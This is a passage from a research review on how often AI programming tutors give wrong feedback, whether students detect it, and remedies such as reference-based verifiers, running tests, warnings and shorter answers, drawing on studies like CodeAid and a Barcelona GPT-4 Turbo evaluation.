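Verifiers seem to do better when they can compare an answer with an expert's. For the Dodona platform, Van Mullem and colleagues had a model score answers to students' questions from 0 to 5 by how well they covered the points in a teacher's answer. Its score matched an expert's exactly 55% of the time and was within one point 92% of the time. The kappa, in a version that gives credit for near misses, was 0.66. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro a correct explanation of each programming contest problem and asked it to judge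 other models' explanations. It agreed with an expert on 18 of 22, a kappa of 0.61.

Both are higher than the 0.12 to 0.43 that *Dean of LLM Tutors* reports for hallucinations, although the tasks differ too much for a close comparison. A course that reuses its exercises could collect teachers' explanations of common mistakes and give the relevant one to the verifier. This won't help with mistakes that no teacher has written about. The verifier can also penalize a correct explanation because it takes a different approach from the teacher's.

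## How often wrong advice reaches students and whether they notice

No check on a tutor's answers catches every false statement, so students have to notice the rest while they are still learning the subject. The number that get through depends on the tutor, what students ask and what the researchers count as an error.

### A term with CodeAid

*CodeAid* (Kazemitabaar, Henley and colleagues, 2024) gives one of the most detailed counts from a whole course, though the models it used are now several generations old. The team, based mainly at the University of Toronto, offered its tutor for 12 weeks to about 700 students in a second-year course on C and systems programming, and 372 of them used it.

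CodeAid tried to help without giving away code. If a student asked how to write something, the model wrote real code, which stayed hidden, and a second request turned the code into pseudo-code, an outline of a program in ordinary language. If a student asked for help with a faulty program, CodeAid did the following:

1. It removed the comments from the student's program and tidied the layout.
2. The model wrote a corrected version, using the student's description of what the program should do.
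3. An ordinary program compared the two versions and labelled the lines that the model had changed, removed or added.
4. The model explained each label.
5. The student saw their own program with the lines highlighted and the explanations attached, but not the corrected version.

None of these steps runs the corrected version, so a wrong correction could lead to a highlighted line with a confident explanation beside it.

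Students asked CodeAid 8,132 questions during the term, not counting follow-ups. Two researchers checked a random sample of 1,749 answers and judged 79% correct, counting even a minor inaccuracy as incorrect. At that rate, CodeAid gave about 1,700 incorrect answers in total. The sample left out 133 very long requests, which may have been harder than average.

| Feature | Answers checked | Correct | Students' average rating (out of 5) |
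|---|---|---|---|
| Explain Code | 95 | 95% | 4.17 |
| Help Write Code | 77 | 92% | 3.29 |
| General Question | 733 | 91% | 4.04 |
| Question from Code | 467 | 66% | 3.28 |
| Help Fix Code | 340 | 63% | 2.67 |

CodeAid was good at answering general questions about C and explaining working code. It was much worse at finding what was wrong with a student's program, which was the second most common reason for using it. Only 42% of its Help Fix Code answers were both correct and helpful.

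Halfway through the course, the team redesigned several features and replaced the original model with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The share of correct answers then rose from 74% to 87%. But students had also shifted away from the two weakest features, which made up 58% of uses before the update and 35% after. If each feature's accuracy had stayed at its average for the term, this shift alone would have raised the share of correct answers from about 76% to 82%. So perhaps half of the improvement came from students asking easier questions.

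The shift may also mean that students had noticed which features were unreliable. One student estimated CodeAid's accuracy at 80%, close to the measured figure, and thought it was about the same as a teaching assistant's. But a student who knows that a fifth of the answers are wrong still may not know which ones. Another student complained that "it can lie to you, and still sound confident".

### Lower error rates in later tutors

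In *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants*, Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2025) report a much lower rate of wrong answers for a tutor that combined GPT-4 with retrieval. They sampled 200 conversations from each of three computing courses at the Colorado School of Mines in spring 2024 and judged 92.33% of the answers correct and helpful, 5.5% unhelpful or off topic, and 2.17% wrong. By comparison, about 68% of CodeAid's answers were correct and helpful.

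The better model probably accounts for much of the difference, but not necessarily all of it. The courses covered hardware and operating systems as well as beginners' Python, and the mix of questions differed from CodeAid's. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the tutor. The 2.17% figure represents only 13 answers, so allowing for chance alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 4%.

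Students in the three courses asked over 20,000 questions that term. If 2.17% of the answers were wrong, students would have received more than 430 wrong answers, or about three for every four users.

The lowest error rate comes from mathematics in UK schools. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors supervised LearnLM, a Google model for teaching, and flagged five of its 3,617 draft messages (0.1%) as factually wrong. One draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and the tutor corrected it to 3 before sending. A programming tutor is unlikely to match this rate, because an explanation of a faulty program has more chances to be wrong than a short message asking a pupil to explain their working.

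### Asking students to judge the feedback

Wrong feedback on a program can go in two directions. *EduWild* (2026), which classifies the failures of chatbots that teachers have set up, calls it a missed error when the chatbot accepts a wrong answer and a false error when it rejects a right one. Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez (2025), in *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT*, counted both for GPT-4 Turbo, using 514 exam answers to five Python problems from first-year students in Barcelona. The model had to say whether each program was correct, list any issues and write a corrected version. Their percentages work out to these counts:

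| Student's program | What GPT-4 Turbo did | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (276) | Called it incorrect | 103 (37%) |
| Faulty (238) | Called it correct | 21 (9%) |
| Faulty (238) | Named at least one real fault | 206 (87%) |
| Faulty (238) | Reported at least one invented issue | 75 (32%) |

The 37% is slightly too high because one problem required an efficient method, and a slow program could pass the tests and still deserve criticism. Without that problem, the figure is 36%. The model is also old. Current models find faults in programs this short far more reliably, but they also sometimes reject correct code.

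Ordinary tests could have blocked all 124 wrong verdicts. Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez suggest that a tutor run the student's program on the tests and withhold the reply if the model's verdict disagrees with the result. This check wouldn't catch the issues the model invented in the 75 faulty programs, because the model correctly judged those programs faulty, so students would have to spot the invented issues themselves.

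To find out whether students could, the researchers sent 11 of them four programs with GPT-4 Turbo's feedback. Two programs were meant to check whether any rotation of a word reads the same backwards. The other two were meant to shorten runs of repeated letters, turning AAABB into A3B2. The students had no time limit and received the programs as Python notebooks, so they could run the code.

| Program | Feedback | Students who accepted it | Average usefulness, according to those students |
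|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations, faulty | Named the real fault | 11 of 11 | 4.4 out of 5 |
| Rotations, faulty | Didn't identify the real faults | 3 of 9 | 4.0 |
| Repeated letters, faulty | Named some of the real faults | 5 of 10 | 3.0 |
| Repeated letters, correct | Reported invented issues | 6 of 10 | 3.7 |

The students were right in 26 of 40 cases. Everyone was right about the first case, a very simple program with a single fault. In the other three, they were right 15 times out of 29, about what guessing would give. Students who accepted the false feedback found it more useful than others found the correct but incomplete feedback on the third program.

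The study had only eleven students, but its conditions made wrong feedback easier to notice, because the researchers asked directly whether the feedback was correct and warned that the code might contain errors. A student who is stuck on homework may not think to question the feedback.

More experienced programmers may not do much better. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are lines of code stating something that should be true at that point in a program. They accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. The Barcelona students had a different task but a similar gap, accepting 76% of the correct feedback and rejecting 53% of the false feedback.

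### Planned errors in statistics and mathematics

Two experiments measured how wrong answers affect learning, though neither was about programming. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topic being practised. The 177 participants could also consult an online textbook and search the web. Every reply had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers offered a small bonus to encourage its use.

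Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) reports that participants had about a 15% chance of reporting one of the chatbot's errors. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% in a group whose chatbot made none.

Some participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already believed. This works badly for people who know little about the subject or have misconceptions about it. Others assumed the chatbot knew better than they did. Participants who trusted it less reported its errors more often.

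The drop in accuracy probably overstates the harm of a typical error, because the planned errors were about exactly what the problems tested, whereas a tutor's mistake is often in a side remark that the student doesn't need. The design was also quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, got a very different result in mathematics. They assigned 252 learners at random to four groups and published their plan for the study in advance. Everyone worked through 12 problems, and only the feedback differed:

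| Feedback | Improvement between the tests before and after | Compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not significant | – |
| All correct | Significant | Larger improvement |
| Errors in half | Not significant | No significant difference |
| Errors in all | Significant | Larger improvement |

Surprisingly, even feedback that always contained errors helped learners. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that noticing the errors made these learners think harder. The learners did rate the feedback as less accurate, and they were more confused and spent more time on the problems than learners without feedback. Feedback with an error may also contain some correct steps. The tests before and after used the same questions, so the improvement might not carry over to new ones.

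The two experiments are easier to reconcile if errors are most harmful when nobody notices them. In the mathematics trial, learners in the all-errors group had 12 chances to discover that the feedback was unreliable. In the statistics experiment, most errors went unreported and accuracy fell sharply. A modern programming tutor is wrong only occasionally, so a student who has had 40 good answers in a row has little reason to doubt the next one.

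Herklotz and colleagues similarly distinguished two kinds of error in GPT-4's feedback on their mock statistics exam. Some were easy to spot and mainly caused frustration or distraction. Others were convincing but wrong explanations, which the researchers expected to do more lasting damage.

### Does running the code help?

Programming students have an advantage over the participants in both experiments because they can often test advice by running code. Pădurean and colleagues show that this can work well in an introductory C course at the University of Auckland, where 917 students described tasks to GPT-4o mini, which wrote the programs. Whenever a program passed the tests, the system tried to plant a small fault in it before the student saw it. In one task, a planted fault started a loop at `size` instead of `size - 1`, much like the mistake in CodeHelp's "Hello World" reply.

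Students could see which tests failed, then edit the code or ask the model again. Their next step solved the problem 90% of the time after the first planted fault in a session, but 51% of the time when the session began with a fault the model had made itself. Planted faults were easier to fix partly because the rest of the program worked, and the median repair changed only four characters. The model's own faults often came from an unclear or mistaken request, and the median repair changed 24 characters.

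So most students can fix a small mistake once a test has exposed it. The study doesn't show whether they would have noticed it by reading, because everyone had the tests. The instructions also warned them that the model was likely to make mistakes.

Students don't always run code when they aren't required to. In *Prompt Programming* (2025), an earlier study of the same platform, students ran about 65% to 70% of the programs that the model wrote. They ran correct programs more often than incorrect ones, so they could apparently tell to some extent which were correct by reading them. In 94 of the 1,749 sampled questions to CodeAid, students asked how a piece of code would behave, which they could often have found out for certain by running it.

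A failed test doesn't settle the matter for a student if the chatbot contradicts it. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes students whose chatbot told them that a solution would work when the test runner showed that it didn't. One student's chatbot failed several times to solve an exercise, then claimed that the exercise's faulty code was correct and there was nothing to solve. A beginner who lacks the confidence to dismiss such a claim could waste hours on it.

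Knowing how to check an answer may help students decide how much to trust it. In *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (2025), 14 students used ChatGPT with Dafny, a language with a built-in program that checks proofs about code. Seven said they trusted ChatGPT, and two of them said one reason was that they could check its suggestions with Dafny.

Being able to run the code isn't enough to make students notice wrong feedback, however. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) draws this conclusion from earlier research on novice programmers, and the Barcelona results are consistent with it. Many of the students who judged the feedback correctly had run the code. But six of ten accepted invented issues in a working program, although a few trial runs would have given them good reason to doubt the feedback.

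Students also can't detect a false explanation by running the code if the fix itself works. If a tutor says that the result of `word.replace(character, '')` needs to be stored because `replace()` is slow, the student will store it and the program will work. The real reason is that strings can't be changed, and the student may not discover this until the same misunderstanding causes a different bug.

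### Warnings, shorter answers and expressed uncertainty

The easiest remedy is a notice that the tutor can make mistakes. CodeAid, CodeHelp, `dcc --help` and the Colorado tutor all displayed one. Liu and colleagues doubted that theirs helped much, since students may have neither the time nor the ability to check every answer.

Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, tested such a notice on 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 in Tokyo. A cartoon fox gave hints on pairs of equations. Some pupils read that the fox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance. The others were told only to read its messages carefully.

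Pupils who saw the warning about the fox asked it for 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others. Perhaps they wanted a second hint to check the first. The two groups didn't differ significantly in error rate or time taken. The fox's hints came from fixed rules and contained no errors, so the experiment couldn't show whether a warning helps pupils catch errors.

The follow-up to the statistics experiment did include errors. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, tried two changes to how the chatbot wrote:

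- **Shorter answers** helped learners detect errors that involved faulty logic, but didn't lead them to consult other sources more often.
- **Constant uncertainty**, where every answer sounded unsure, made learners less likely to adopt wrong answers, but had mixed effects on how much they learned.

Shorter answers look worthwhile for a programming tutor. Constant uncertainty has an obvious weakness, because it doesn't tell the student which answers to check. The probability that an answer with a warning is wrong is

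P(wrong | warning) = e × c / (e × c + (1 − e) × f)

Here e is the share of answers that are wrong, c is the share of wrong answers that carry a warning, and f is the share of right answers that carry one. If every answer has a warning, c and f are both 1 and the result is e. The student learns that the tutor is sometimes wrong, but not whether the answer on the screen is more likely to be wrong than any other.

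Students could learn more from a selective warning, even one from a poor verifier. The typical verifier of feedback on high-school students' Python programs caught only about a quarter of the bad feedback, but about 34% of the feedback it flagged would be wrong, compared with 6% of the rest. A one-in-three chance of a mistake may not justify withholding an answer, but a student might reasonably want to know about it. However, three-quarters of the bad feedback would carry no warning, and students might trust it more as a result.

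One teacher interviewed by Kazemitabaar and colleagues wanted CodeAid to show recent wrong answers from each feature, which would show students that they should trust Help Fix Code less than Explain Code. Another suggested that CodeAid mark a line as possibly faulty, rather than definitely faulty, and ask the student whether it did what they intended. A student who traced the line to answer the question might discover that nothing was wrong with it.

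Students can also practise on wrong answers. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) recommends giving them a mix of output that is right, obviously wrong, subtly wrong, or right for the wrong reason, along with tests and documentation to check it against. The Auckland exercise with planted faults was practice of this kind. Students described it as useful, but the researchers didn't test whether it made students better at catching errors later.

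### Whether imperfect help is better than none

A teacher could still argue that a tutor with occasional errors is better than no tutor. The mathematics trial tested this most directly. Two of its three feedback groups improved more than the group without feedback, but the group with errors in half of its feedback did not, so it isn't safe to assume that any help is better than none. However, a tutor that is wrong 2% of the time is much closer to the group whose feedback was all correct.

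The statistics experiment compared a chatbot that made errors with one that didn't, so it can't show how participants would have done without a chatbot. It does allow a rough estimate of how much errors lower practice accuracy. If a wrong answer lowers accuracy from about 63% to 28%, a tutor that is wrong 2% of the time lowers the average by 0.7 percentage points. At CodeAid's error rate of 21%, the average falls by about 7 points. Correct answers could easily make up for the 0.7-point loss, and perhaps for the 7-point loss.

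Evidence from programming courses is weaker. In the course that Heickal and Lan studied, prose hints were linked to success but may not have caused it, and EduGuard's small pilot compared EduGuard with another tutor rather than with no help.

If the tutor is taken away, students may still use other AI. In an anonymous survey of 200 students after the CodeAid course, 57% said they had used ChatGPT, although the course had forbidden it. At night, students often have no one else to ask. Students in Colorado used their tutor heavily from 6 p.m. to 1 a.m., when few teaching assistants are available.

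Van Mullem and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash's answers to beginners' programming questions scored higher than typical answers from teachers. Even so, they built a tool in which the model drafts an answer and a teacher reviews and edits it before the student sees it. The UK mathematics trial used human tutors in a similar way. Having a person review answers brings in someone who knows the subject, but it takes teachers' time and makes students wait.

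The harm also varied among students. In the statistics experiment, non-native English speakers and participants with less chatbot experience were less likely to report errors. Accuracy fell further for women and for participants who knew less about the subject. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* cites a similar pattern among novice programmers, where stronger students could ignore poor suggestions while struggling students could be misled further.

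Li suggests that teachers wait to introduce chatbots until students have learned the basics, for instance until they are revising for a test. That would protect the students least able to spot errors, but it would also withhold help from those who ask for it most. In Colorado, students used the tutor more in introductory courses than in advanced ones.
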